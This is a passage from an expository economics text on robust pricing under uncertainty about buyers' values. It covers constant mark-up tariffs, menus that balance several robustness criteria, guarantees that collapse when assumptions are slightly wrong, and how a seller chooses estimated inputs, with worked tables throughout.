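Competition between bidders helps much more. Suppose the average value is at least 60 percent of the highest possible value, and there are twelve bidders whose values are not negatively correlated. An English auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left, then earns more than 80 percent of the surplus even without a reserve price, compared with 42 percent for the best posted price.

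### A constant mark-up on cost

The result is much better for a good of variable quantity or quality. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2023), in *Cost Based Nonlinear Pricing*, assume that supplying q costs q^η/η. Here η is greater than 1 and is the elasticity of cost, so raising q by 1 percent raises the cost by about η percent. The running case of q²/2 has η = 2. The seller knows η but nothing about the distribution of values except that the expected surplus is finite.

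The efficient quantity for a buyer with value v is v^(1/(η−1)). If the seller offers every buyer the same fraction z of his efficient quantity, then by the envelope formula her revenue from each buyer is proportional to z and her cost to z^η. Her profit from a buyer of any value is therefore proportional to z − z^η. Profit is largest at z = η^(−1/(η−1)).

A very simple tariff produces these quantities. The seller charges η times her cost, so the price of q is q^η. The buyer maximises vq − q^η and takes q = (v/η)^(1/(η−1)), which is the fraction z of the efficient quantity. The seller's profit is (1 − 1/η)q^η, and the available surplus is (1 − 1/η)v^(η/(η−1)). Dividing one by the other gives

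share of surplus = η^(−η/(η−1)).

The value v cancels, so the seller earns exactly this share from every buyer and therefore under every distribution. The mark-up on every unit is η − 1 as a fraction of cost, or (η − 1)/η as a fraction of price.

| Cost elasticity η | Price as a multiple of cost | Seller's share of surplus | Buyers' share | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 1 | close to 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
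| 1.5 | 1.5 | 30% | 44% | 26% |
| 2 | 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 19% | 58% | 23% |
| 10 | 10 | 8% | 77% | 15% |

As η falls to 1, the seller's share rises to 1/e. As η grows without limit, supplying less than one unit becomes almost free and supplying more becomes prohibitively expensive. The good becomes in effect indivisible, and the guaranteed share falls to zero, as it did above.

### Why no menu guarantees a larger share

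The proof uses Pareto distributions, in which the share of buyers with values above v is v^(−α) for v above 1. The virtual value is then v(1 − 1/α), which equals v/η when α = η/(η − 1). A seller who knew this distribution would set marginal cost, q^(η−1), equal to v/η, and so would choose the same quantities that the constant mark-up produces.

At this value of α the average surplus is infinite and the ratio is undefined, so Bergemann and colleagues use slightly larger values and let α fall toward it. The surplus is then finite, and the best menu earns a share ((α − 1)/α)^(η/(η−1)) of it. With η = 2, this share is 44 percent at α = 3 and 27 percent at α = 2.1, and it tends to 25 percent as α falls to 2. So in this case, for any share above 25 percent, there is a distribution under which even a seller who knows the distribution earns less than that share.

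As nature adds buyers with higher and higher values for an indivisible good, the average value grows with ln h, where h is the highest value, but an informed seller still earns exactly 1. With convex costs, the surplus also grows with ln h, but each new group of buyers takes a larger quantity at a higher price, so profit grows with the surplus. Bergemann and colleagues use the comparison with the indivisible good to stress how much a convex cost strengthens the guarantee.

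A seller who knows the lowest and highest values can do somewhat better. Her best menu again earns the same share β from every value, but now it gives the efficient quantity to the buyer with the highest value. For the cost q²/2, the quantities satisfy

(v − q(v)) q′(v) = βv.

The right-hand side was a constant in the known-mean menu, which made profit linear, but here profit rises in proportion to the surplus. Solving this equation for values between 1 and h gives the last column of the next table.

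| Highest value as a multiple of the lowest | Guaranteed share, indivisible good | Guaranteed share, cost q²/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 55% |
| 10 | 30% | 36% |
| 100 | 18% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 28% |
| no limit | 0 | 25% |

The guaranteed share depends only on the ratio of the highest value to the lowest. If the lowest value is zero, knowing the highest does not raise the share above 25 percent.

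### The running case with cost q²/2

With η = 2, the seller charges q² for q units. A buyer with value v takes q = v/2, half the efficient quantity, and pays v²/4. The seller's profit is v²/8, a quarter of the available surplus of v²/2. The buyer gains v²/4, and the remaining v²/8 is lost. The seller excludes no buyer, however low his value.

If the mean value is 1/2, the average of v² is at least 1/4, so the menu earns at least 1/32, or about 0.031. If values are uniform on [0,1], it earns 1/24, or about 0.042, which is half what a seller who knew the distribution would earn.

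| Distribution of values, mean 1/2 | Available surplus | Constant mark-up | Known-mean menu | Best menu for uniform values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0 |
| 98% at 0.49, the rest at 1 | 0.128 | 0.032 | 0.064 | 0.005 |
| Uniform on [0,1] | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.125 |

A seller who knows that values lie in [0,1] and average 1/2 should use the known-mean menu rather than the constant mark-up, because with that mean the known-mean menu always earns at least 0.064 and the mark-up earns at most 1/16, or 0.0625. The mark-up menu is for a seller who does not know the mean. Its tariff does not depend on demand, so she can post it before learning whether typical values are 0.5 or 500.

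In *Procurement without Priors*, Bergemann and colleagues make the same point about a public agency that buys from suppliers with unknown costs. The agency has to write one rule for contracts of every size, so it needs one whose performance does not depend on scale. The equivalent of the constant mark-up is to pay the supplier a fixed fraction of the quantity's value to the agency.

### Buyers also do well

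For every distribution of values, buyers do at least as well under the menu with the best guarantee for the seller as under the menu she would choose if she knew the distribution. With uniform values and cost q²/2, buyers gain 0.083 on average under the guarantee menu, compared with 0.042 under the menu chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

For this cost the proof is short. A seller who knows the distribution supplies q equal to the virtual value where that is positive, so her profit Π is half the average of q², and so is her cost. Buyers therefore pay 2Π in total and gain the average of vq, less 2Π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of vq is at most the square root of the average of v² times the average of q², which is 2√(SΠ), where S is the available surplus. If the informed seller takes a share b = Π/S, buyers get at most

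2(√b − b)

of the surplus. This is never more than 1/2, which is what the constant mark-up always leaves them. Every buyer also keeps the same fraction of the surplus he could generate. Under the random price for the indivisible good, by contrast, a buyer with value v keeps a fraction ln v/(1 + ln h), which is nothing for the lowest value and 70 percent for the highest when h = 10.

### What the seller still has to know

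The seller needs to know her cost function. If the elasticity of cost varies with quantity, Bergemann and colleagues let the mark-up vary with it. Let γ(q) be the elasticity of marginal cost, which is η − 1 in the constant case. They set the marginal price at (1 + γ(q))c′(q), and adding this up gives the tariff

T(q) = q c′(q).

The buyer pays the marginal cost of his last unit for every unit he buys. The seller earns the same profit as if she could take the whole surplus from a buyer whose value was lower by the factor 1 + γ(q).

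If γ always lies between a lower limit γ₁ and an upper limit γ₂, this tariff earns at least

(1/(1 + γ₂))^((1+γ₁)/γ₁)

of the surplus. The bound can be very cautious. With a marginal cost of 0.1q + 0.9q², γ runs from 1 to 2 and the bound is 11 percent, but the tariff actually earns between 19 and 25 percent from every buyer. With a cost of 0.2q + q²/2, γ starts at zero and the bound says nothing. Yet the tariff, 0.2q + q², still earns exactly a quarter of the surplus, because a constant unit cost only lowers everyone's value by 0.2.

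Small errors in the seller's estimate of cost reduce her share of the surplus only slightly. Suppose she charges q² because she thinks supply costs q²/2, but it actually costs m times as much. Her share of the surplus is then m(2 − m)/4. If cost is 20 percent above or below her estimate, she earns 24 percent of the surplus instead of 25 percent. If cost is double her estimate, she earns nothing.

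A second version of the result covers buyers who value each additional unit less than the last, and a seller with a constant unit cost. If each buyer's demand has the same known elasticity ε, greater than 1, the best tariff charges the same price for every unit, ε/(ε − 1) times cost. It guarantees a share of ((ε − 1)/ε)^ε, which is 1/4 at ε = 2. This version needs a stronger assumption, since a seller who does not know what buyers would pay may not know how they respond to prices either. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge this and prove that the same guarantee holds if the elasticity varies within limits.

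### How menus score on each other's criteria

A menu built to do well on one criterion may do badly on the others. Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024), in *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, measure this loss for an indivisible good with no cost. They score each menu on each criterion, with 100 percent for the best achievable. The profit score is the menu's guaranteed profit divided by the highest profit any menu can guarantee. The regret score is the lowest worst-case regret any menu can achieve divided by the menu's own worst-case regret. The ratio score is the menu's guaranteed ratio divided by the highest ratio any menu can guarantee.

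They measure regret and the ratio against the revenue from the best single price for the true distribution, instead of the buyer's value. When values lie in [0,1] with a mean of 1/2, that revenue can be anything from 0.187 to 0.5. The three rules therefore choose different menus even when the seller knows the mean, whereas they would choose the same one if she compared her profit with the whole surplus.

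The next table gives the lowest scores across a grid of cases in which the known statistic takes values such as 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. The highest possible value is always 1.

| What the seller also knows | Profit menu, scored on regret / ratio | Regret menu, scored on profit / ratio | Ratio menu, scored on profit / regret | Combined menu, on its worst criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58% / 75% | 45% / 44% | 68% / 93% | 92% |
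| Mean and variance | 51% / 67% | 49% / 58% | 78% / 71% | 86% |
| Median | 41% / 34% | 0 / 0 | 41% / 52% | 61% |
| Lowest value | 41% / 33% | 0 / 0 | 31% / 53% | 58% |

The regret menu tends to do worst because it often puts no probability on low prices. But when the median is known to be high, for example, it has the best overall score of the three.

The last column comes from a fourth menu, chosen to maximize its lowest score across the three criteria. To find it, Anunrojwong and colleagues fix a target score and solve a linear program to check whether any random price reaches it on all three criteria. They raise the target until none does.

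When the lowest value is known, the schedules already derived reproduce the last row of the table. The worst case in that row is a lowest value of 0.1. With values rescaled to run from 1 to 10, this is the example with h = 10.

| Menu, values from 1 to 10 | Lowest profit | Largest regret | Lowest share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 1 | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Regret-minimising random price | 0 | 3.68 | 0 |
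| Random price for the ratio | 0.30 | 6.97 | 30% |
| Combined menu | 0.58 | 6.30 | 18% |

The combined menu charges 1 with probability 0.58, which secures the minimum profit. It spreads another 0.15 of the probability over prices from 3.3 to 7.7, with density 0.177/p, to keep payments in proportion to values. It spreads the remaining 0.27 over prices from 7.7 to 10, with density 1/p, to keep regret constant.

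The combined menu scores 58 percent on every criterion here, so it gives up 42 percent of the best possible profit guarantee. When values range only from 1 to 2, it scores 82 percent, while a price of 1 scores 69 percent on its worst criterion. When the mean is known, a seller can limit her loss to at most 8 percent on every criterion, so she hardly needs to choose between them.

More information does not always raise the combined score, whose lowest value is 92 percent when the mean is known but 86 percent when the variance is known too. Extra information narrows the set of possible distributions, which helps the menu, but it also improves the best achievable result on each criterion, against which the menu is scored.

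The criteria can also favor different single prices. *Robust Competitive Ratio for Deterministic Monopoly Pricing* shows that, for a seller who knows the mean, the dispersion and the highest value, the same distribution gives a price both its lowest ratio and its lowest revenue. The price with the best worst-case ratio still differs from the price with the best worst-case revenue, but it is no longer always the higher of the two when the highest value is known.

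## What happens to the guarantee when the assumed range or moment is wrong?

The constant mark-up earns its share of the surplus whatever buyers' values are, because the seller assumes nothing about them when she sets it. The guarantees of the other schedules depend on her assumptions about the mean, the variance or the range. She still earns at least her guarantee if she assumes too low a mean, too high a top value or too large a variance, but the opposite errors cost her money. To see how much, suppose she assumes a mean of 1/2 and a top value of 1, and one of these is wrong.

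### Assuming too high a mean

For the indivisible good with no cost, the known-mean schedule collects 0.596(v − 0.187) from a buyer with value v above 0.187, and nothing from anyone below. If the true mean is m, the seller's expected profit is therefore at least

0.596(m − 0.187),

and exactly this if nobody's value is below 0.187. The guarantee falls in a straight line, by about 0.006 for every 0.01 that she has overstated the mean, and reaches zero at a true mean of 0.187. Near 1/2, overstating the mean by 1 percent costs her about 1.6 percent of the guarantee. With the best single price, 0.293, the guarantee is 0.414(m − 0.293), and the same error costs her 2.4 percent.

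| True mean | Schedule for a mean of 1/2 | Best schedule for the true mean | Single price of 0.293 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.086 |
| 0.45 | 0.157 | 0.158 | 0.065 |
| 0.4 | 0.127 | 0.132 | 0.044 |
| 0.3 | 0.068 | 0.087 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.050 | 0 |

Most of the fall in the second column happens because buyers value the good less, and better prices could not have prevented it. At a true mean of 0.4, the seller guarantees 0.127, and the best schedule for that mean guarantees only 0.005 more. Her prices start to matter when the error is large, as at a true mean of 0.2, where the best schedule guarantees six times as much as hers.

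### Assuming too low a top value

The schedule for a top value of 1 never charges more than 1, so a buyer with value 2 pays the same on average as a buyer with value 1, which is 0.485. If values really run up to 2, nature can put 17 percent of buyers at 2 and the rest at 0.187, where they pay nothing. The mean is still 1/2, but the seller's profit is 0.17 × 0.485, or about 0.084, less than half of the 0.187 she expected. If values run up to H, the guarantee is

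0.152/(H − 0.187).

The guarantee is 0.116 when the top value H is 1.5 and 0.015 when H is 10, and it tends to zero as H grows. A seller who had known that the top value was 10 could have guaranteed 0.087.

The loss is 0.596 times the average amount by which values exceed the assumed maximum of 1, counting the excess as zero for buyers with values below 1. Here 17 percent of buyers have values 1 above that maximum, so the loss is 0.103. If only 1 percent of buyers had value 2 and the mean were still 1/2, the loss would be at most 0.006.

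The schedule's guarantee depends on the *capped mean* c, the average value when every value above 1 counts as 1. The seller earns at least 0.596(c − 0.187), however high the top value is. In the example, c is only 0.327. An error in the top value hurts the seller because they have treated the ordinary mean as if it were the capped mean.

### Assuming too small a variance

A seller who knows the mean and a cap on the variance keeps her profit from each buyer above a parabola. With a mean of 1/2 and a cap of 1/12, the parabola is 1.205v − 0.619v² − 0.206. Its average depends only on the mean and variance, so if the true variance is larger than 1/12 by Δ, she earns at least

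0.190 − 0.619Δ.

This bound is exact for true variances up to about 0.147. If the variance is 0.12, the seller guarantees 0.167, compared with 0.172 under the best schedule for a cap of 0.12. If the variance is twice what she assumed, she still guarantees at least 0.138. Overstating the mean lowers her guarantee by about 0.586 per unit of overstatement, nearly the same rate as under the schedule for a known top value.

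A few extreme buyers can raise the variance a lot without doing much harm. Suppose one buyer in a thousand has value 10, the others have a variance of 1/12, and the overall mean is still 1/2. The variance is then about 0.174, and the formula gives a guarantee of only 0.134. Yet the seller earns at least 0.184, because the extreme buyers lower the others' average by only 0.01. The schedule is therefore safer than the error in the variance alone would suggest.

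### Assuming too narrow a range when minimising regret

If a seller who minimises regret believes that values lie between 1/2 and 1, her regret is 0.347 for every value in that range. Her prices start at 1/2, so she sells nothing to a buyer whose value is just below that. If the true range extends even slightly below 1/2, her largest regret rises from 0.347 to about 0.5, and her lowest expected profit falls from 0.153 to zero.

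A narrower range can reduce the seller's largest regret when the range is correct, but it makes the jump larger because she puts more probability on the bottom price. If she believes that values lie between 0.9 and 1, her largest regret is 0.095 if she is right, but about 0.9 if a buyer's value is just below 0.9.

Regret rises continuously when buyers' values exceed the top of the assumed range. A schedule designed for the range [0,1] charges a buyer with a value above 1 the same as a buyer with value 1, so regret rises one for one with the excess. The largest regret within the range is 0.368, and a buyer with value 1.2 raises it to 0.568. A schedule designed for the range [0,1.2] would have limited it to 0.441.

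### Costly supply and missing sizes

For the divisible good with cost q²/2, the known-mean menu of Carrasco and colleagues earns the seller 0.269(v − 0.262) from a buyer whose value v is between 0.262 and 1, and nothing from buyers with lower values. The largest item is one unit, on which the seller earns 0.198. If values actually run up to 2, buyers with values above 1 still take one unit. In the worst case, some buyers have value 2 and the rest have value 0.262 and buy nothing, so the guarantee falls from 0.064 to 0.027.

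The constant mark-up still guarantees 0.031, so it overtakes the known-mean menu once the true top value passes about 1.77.

The seller can recover much of this loss by offering sizes larger than one unit. Suppose she charges marginal cost plus 0.209 for each unit beyond the first. No buyer with a value of 1 or less wants these sizes, so her guarantee is unchanged if the top value is 1. A buyer with value v above 1.209 buys v − 0.209 units, and her profit rises with his value again. Her guarantee is then 0.050 for any top value above 1.209, even if values have no upper limit. This does not work for the indivisible good, because there is no larger size to sell.

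The seller can get a higher guarantee, 0.0625, from the fixed-margin tariff q²/2 + q/4, and this guarantee needs no upper bound on values. It does depend on the mean, and is (m − 1/4)/4 when the true mean is m. If m is below 0.293, the constant mark-up guarantees more.

### Guarantees that collapse

Most of these losses grow gradually with the error, but the loss at the bottom of the range is sudden. Ball and Kattwinkel make this distinction precise. They call a menu's guarantee robust if expected profit cannot fall far below it at distributions just outside the ambiguity set. Formally, take any sequence of distributions F₁, F₂, … that converges to a distribution in the set or on its boundary. The guarantee is robust if, for every such sequence,

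lim inf Π(m, Fₙ) ≥ the guarantee of m,

where Π(m, F) is again the expected profit of menu m under F. Convergence is in the weak sense, meaning that the Prokhorov distance to the limit, described earlier, shrinks to zero.

Their leading example is a seller who knows only the median value, λ. If she charges λ, at least half the buyers accept, so she guarantees λ/2. No menu guarantees more, because half the buyers might have value 0 and the other half λ. But if the other half have value λ − ε instead, for any positive ε, she sells nothing. With λ = 1/2, a fall of 0.001 in the median can reduce her profit from 0.25 to zero.

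The seller could protect herself with little loss of guaranteed revenue by charging slightly less. At a price of 0.45 she guarantees 0.225, and this guarantee holds as long as the median is at least 0.45. The problem may also be uncommon in this form, because a seller usually learns the median by charging λ and seeing half the buyers accept, which is direct evidence about demand at that price. The danger is then that values fall after she has measured them, for example because a rival cuts its price.

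In a 2025 revision, Ball and Kattwinkel prove that the example is typical. If a menu and a distribution form a saddle point, the seller earns a positive profit, and the worst-case distribution has only finitely many values, then the menu's guarantee is not robust. The result holds whenever buyers can pay money and there are, close to every type of buyer, others who value every item slightly less.

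The proof has three steps. First, at least one of the values that nature uses must have buyers who are profitable but gain nothing from buying. Otherwise the seller could slightly raise the price of every profitable item and keep all her profitable customers. Second, a buyer whose value is just below that one strictly prefers not to buy, since nothing on the menu gives even the higher-value buyer a positive gain. Third, if nature lowers those buyers' values, however slightly, the seller loses at least their share of the market times the profit on each.

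Every menu that maximises guaranteed profit when the seller knows only the range can lose its whole guarantee if values fall slightly below the assumed minimum, because the worst case puts every buyer at that minimum. In the earlier example with values in [1,2] and cost q²/2, a buyer with value 1 gains nothing from the one-item menu, the cost-plus tariff or the menu with a quantity floor, so if every buyer has value 0.99, the seller sells nothing. The random price that maximises the guaranteed share of surplus for values between 1 and 10 fails in the same way, because it equals 1 with positive probability. If every buyer has value 0.99, the seller's share falls from 30 percent to zero.

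By contrast, a guarantee is always robust if the seller's profit from a buyer is a bounded and continuous function of his value. This holds for the random prices for a known mean, for a capped variance and for regret over the range [0,1], and for the known-mean menu with costly supply. Under each of these, a buyer just above the lowest value served gets very little of the good, so profit falls little when he drops out. A single posted price is also robust if the seller chooses it to maximise profit against one estimated distribution and no positive fraction of buyers has a value exactly equal to the price.

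Ball and Kattwinkel warn more generally that a simple menu from a worst-case calculation may be simple because of the chosen ambiguity set, and may be no more reliable than the standard answer. If a posted price p is best for some distribution, it also maximises guaranteed profit over the set of all distributions under which at least as many buyers would accept p as under the original. Every ordinary monopoly price is therefore a maxmin price for some ambiguity set.

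### Why moments are safer than ranges

Ball and Kattwinkel also prove that some ambiguity sets make every menu's guarantee robust. These include sets that fix the averages of continuous functions of the value, such as the mean and the variance, provided the fixed averages are not at the edge of what is possible.

If an assumed moment is slightly wrong, changing the values of a few buyers can correct it, which limits how far profit can fall below the guarantee. Suppose a menu's guarantee covers all distributions with mean 1/2, but half the buyers have value 0 and half have value 0.98, so the true mean is 0.49. Moving just under 1 percent of all buyers from 0.98 to 2 would raise the mean to 1/2, and the menu would then earn at least its guarantee. Since the two distributions differ for less than 1 percent of buyers, expected profit under the original one can fall below the guarantee by at most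 1 percent of the largest profit the menu can earn from a single buyer.

No such repair works for a median. If half the buyers have value 0 and half have value 0.98, restoring a median of 1 requires changing the values of half the buyers. A range has the same problem. If the set requires values of at least 1 and every buyer has value 0.99, every buyer's value has to change. Ball and Kattwinkel list other sets that lack the property, including sets that fix the distribution of each good's value separately and sets of distributions within a given relative entropy of a model.

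The argument requires a limit on the profit from each buyer, but not on buyers' values. A seller who knows the mean and a cap on the second moment, but no top value, never charges more than some finite price for the indivisible good, so her guarantee is positive and robust. Without a limit on profit per buyer, the conclusion can fail, as it does with the fixed-margin tariff q²/2 + q/4. Suppose that one buyer in a million has value 500,000 and the rest have value 0. The mean is 1/2, and the seller earns about 0.125 per buyer, all of it from the one high-value buyer. Without him she earns nothing, although the other buyers are unchanged. The guarantee of 0.0625 holds if the mean is 1/2, but a seller cannot know the mean when it depends on one buyer in a million.

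This is consistent with the large loss when the top value is 2 instead of 1, because knowing the mean and the top value combines a moment condition with a range. Ball and Kattwinkel show that such combinations are not safe for every menu. Suppose the seller knows that the mean is 1/2 and that values lie between 0.4 and 1. A price of 0.4 always sells, so it guarantees 0.4. If the lowest value is in fact 0.399, 83 percent of buyers could have that value and the rest a value of 1, and she would earn only 0.067.

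The random price for a known mean avoids this problem because its payments are continuous, and its guarantee is robust in Ball and Kattwinkel's sense. The loss from a wrong top value is consistent with this. The distribution that cuts the guarantee to 0.084 puts 17 percent of buyers at 2, far from any distribution on [0,1] with mean 1/2, and the loss shrinks as the average amount by which values exceed 1 shrinks. Robustness in this sense means that a small enough error in the assumption causes only a small loss, but it doesn't limit the loss when the assumption is badly wrong.

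### Spreading out the bottom price

When an ambiguity set is unsafe, Ball and Kattwinkel propose enlarging it slightly and solving the problem again. The larger set contains every distribution within a small Wasserstein distance r of the original set, where r limits the average shift in buyers' values. The best menu for the larger set always has a robust guarantee.

If the lowest value a is at most 1/e, Bergemann and Schlag's regret schedule remains optimal for every r, but its largest regret rises from 1/e to 1/e + r. No menu can avoid this increase, because nature can use the whole allowance r to give a tiny share of buyers enormous values.

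If a is above 1/e, the schedule changes. The seller keeps the density 1/p above a, but instead of putting the probability 1 + ln a on the price a itself, she spreads it over slightly lower prices, with density α/p between κ and a, where

κ = a(ae)^(−1/α).

The number α falls as r rises, from very large values to 2, and then stays there. Revenue now rises steeply between κ and a, at α times the rate of the buyer's value, where before it jumped. The largest expected regret over the enlarged set is a − α(a − κ) + (α − 1)r. (The paper prints the second α as if r were 1, which is a slip.)

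For a = 1/2, α reaches 2 at r ≈ 0.0053, and the extra prices run from 0.429 to 0.5. The table compares regret for individual buyers.

| Buyer's value | Original schedule, bottom of 0.5 | Repaired schedule, α = 2 | Schedule for the range [0,1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.408 | 0.368 |
| 0.49 | 0.490 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.347 | 0.358 | 0.368 |

The repair raises regret by 0.011 if the range is right and lowers it by 0.122 for a buyer with value 0.49. In this example, though, the seller hardly needs it. She could ignore the assumed lowest value and use the schedule for [0,1], which would raise regret by another 0.010 but protect her from any error in that value.

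The repair helps more when the range is narrow. With a = 0.9 and α = 10, the extra prices run from 0.823 to 0.9. Regret inside the range rises from 0.095 to 0.130, but regret from a buyer with value 0.89 falls from 0.89 to 0.22. The schedule for [0,1] would have a regret of 0.368 throughout. Assuming a slightly lower bottom, such as 0.85, would only move the jump in regret from 0.9 to 0.85.

### Sharing the profit with the buyer

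A seller with a menu of several items faces a further risk, because a buyer whose value is slightly lower than the seller thought may switch to a much less profitable item instead of walking away. Madarász and Prat (2017), in *Sellers with misspecified models*, show that an error in the seller's model of buyers' preferences can then cause a large loss that does not vanish as the error shrinks. They propose that the seller find the best menu for her model and then cut each price by a fixed fraction of the profit she would have made on that item.

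Suppose a seller's model has equal numbers of buyers with values 1, 1.5 and 2, and supplying q units costs q²/2. The best menu offers one unit for 1.5 and two units for 3.5. Buyers with value 1 buy nothing, those with value 1.5 each bring a profit of 1, and those with value 2 each bring 1.5. Her average profit is 0.833 per buyer. If every value is actually 0.01 lower than she assumed, the middle buyers stop buying, the top buyers switch from two units to one, and her average profit falls to 0.333.

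A flat discount does not solve this. If she takes 0.03 off both prices, the middle buyers return, but the top buyers still prefer one unit because the difference between the two prices is unchanged. Her average profit is then 0.647. If she instead cuts each price by 3 percent of her profit on that item, one unit costs 1.47 and two units cost 3.455. The discount is now larger on two units, so the top buyers choose them again, and her average profit is 0.808. She also earns 0.808 if her model was right, which is 3 percent less than she would have earned without the discount.

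An earlier version, *Screening with an Approximate Type Space* (Madarász and Prat, 2010), gives the general argument. The seller's model contains a finite list of typical buyers. She knows that each real buyer is within a distance ε of the typical buyer who represents him, and that his gain from any item changes by at most K for each unit of distance. Madarász and Prat choose units in which the largest possible profit from a buyer is 1. If she gives back a fraction δ of her profit, a real buyer may still choose a different item from his typical counterpart, but only one whose original profit was lower by at most 2Kε/δ. A larger discount costs more directly and limits this damage more tightly. The sum δ + 2Kε/δ is smallest at

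δ = √(2Kε).

Comparing the result with the best menu for the true preferences uses this bound twice, so the total loss is at most 4√(2Kε), which tends to zero with ε. No such bound holds if the seller posts the model's menu unchanged. Madarász and Prat prove that any scheme that starts from the model's best menu and adjusts prices must include some profit sharing for the loss to vanish.

Their argument does not require buyers to differ in only one respect, so it is useful for sellers with complicated products. The bound is very cautious, however. In the three-value example with an error of 0.01, the formula prescribes giving back 14 percent of profit when 2 percent would have been enough, and the bound on the loss exceeds the whole profit. The bound is informative only when the error is below about 0.005. In practice, the result supports giving larger discounts on more profitable items but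 leaves the size of the discounts to judgement. If the seller is also uncertain of ε, they suggest adding to the bound the probability that she is wrong times the whole profit.

The scheme also differs from Ball and Kattwinkel's in what the seller has to know. Madarász and Prat assume that the share of real buyers around each typical buyer matches the model, so the discount protects the seller against errors in preferences but not against having fewer high-value buyers than she thought.

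### Choosing the inputs

A seller who estimates the mean from data should use a lower confidence limit, because only the lowest possible mean affects her schedule and guarantee, as Kos and Messner found. She should use an upper confidence limit for the variance.

Suppose the seller has observed the values of n buyers, all between 0 and 1, and their average is 1/2. Hoeffding's inequality implies, with at least 95 percent confidence, that the true mean is above 1/2 − √(ln 20/(2n)). The table shows what happens if she uses this limit, and what happens if she ignores it and the true mean is at the limit.

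| Buyers observed | Lower limit for the mean | Guarantee, schedule for the limit | Guarantee at the limit, schedule for 1/2 | Guarantee if the mean is 1/2, schedule for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0 | 0.127 |
| 100 | 0.378 | 0.122 | 0.114 | 0.180 |
| 1,000 | 0.461 | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| 10,000 | 0.488 | 0.179 | 0.179 | 0.187 |

With a hundred observations or more, the choice between the two schedules makes little difference to profit. The confidence limit is then mainly useful for knowing how much profit the seller can count on, which at a hundred observations is 0.122 rather than 0.187. With ten observations, the cautious schedule is clearly better if she cares about the guarantee, though it gives up about a third of the guarantee if the true mean is 1/2.

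A seller who observes only whether buyers accept a price can find a lower bound on the capped mean, which is the area under the demand curve up to a price of 1. She can try each of the prices 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 on a different group of buyers and add up a tenth of the share who accept at each. Demand never rises with the price, so the total cannot exceed the capped mean, apart from sampling error. If values are uniform on [0,1], the total is 0.45, and the schedule for a capped mean of 0.45 guarantees 0.158.

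With this procedure, the seller also needs no margin on the top value. She treats the highest price at which she has evidence as the top value and uses the capped mean for that price. Any number of buyers can have higher values without lowering her guarantee.

The seller needs a margin if her estimate of the mean comes from an outside source, such as a survey or an industry average, that may include buyers with values above her assumed top. The next table gives the guarantee for the indivisible good when buyers' mean value is 1/2, for different assumed and true top values.

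| Assumed top value | True top 1 | True top 1.5 | True top 2 | True top 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.187 | 0.116 | 0.084 | 0.040 |
| 1.25 | 0.165 | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.047 |
| 1.5 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.111 | 0.053 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.109 |

Doubling the assumed top value from 1 to 2 lowers the seller's guarantee by 0.051 if the true top is 1 and raises it by 0.052 if the true top is 2. For smaller margins, each 1 percent added to the assumed top lowers the guarantee by about 0.6 percent if the margin was not needed, and raises it by about the same if the true top is slightly higher than she assumed. A margin is worthwhile only if she thinks the true top is about as likely as not to be higher. If her assumption could be several times too low, a generous margin is safer, since the guarantee for an assumed top of 4 is still more than half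 of what she could have had with a top of 1.

Once the seller is using the random price, she can use her revenue to check her assumptions. Average revenue per buyer is at least 0.596(c − 0.187), so the capped mean c is at most 0.187 plus average revenue divided by 0.596. If she posts the schedule for a mean of 1/2 and earns 0.15 per buyer over a long period, the capped mean is at most 0.438. Either the mean is below 1/2 or some buyers have values above 1, and either way she should recalculate the schedule using 0.438.
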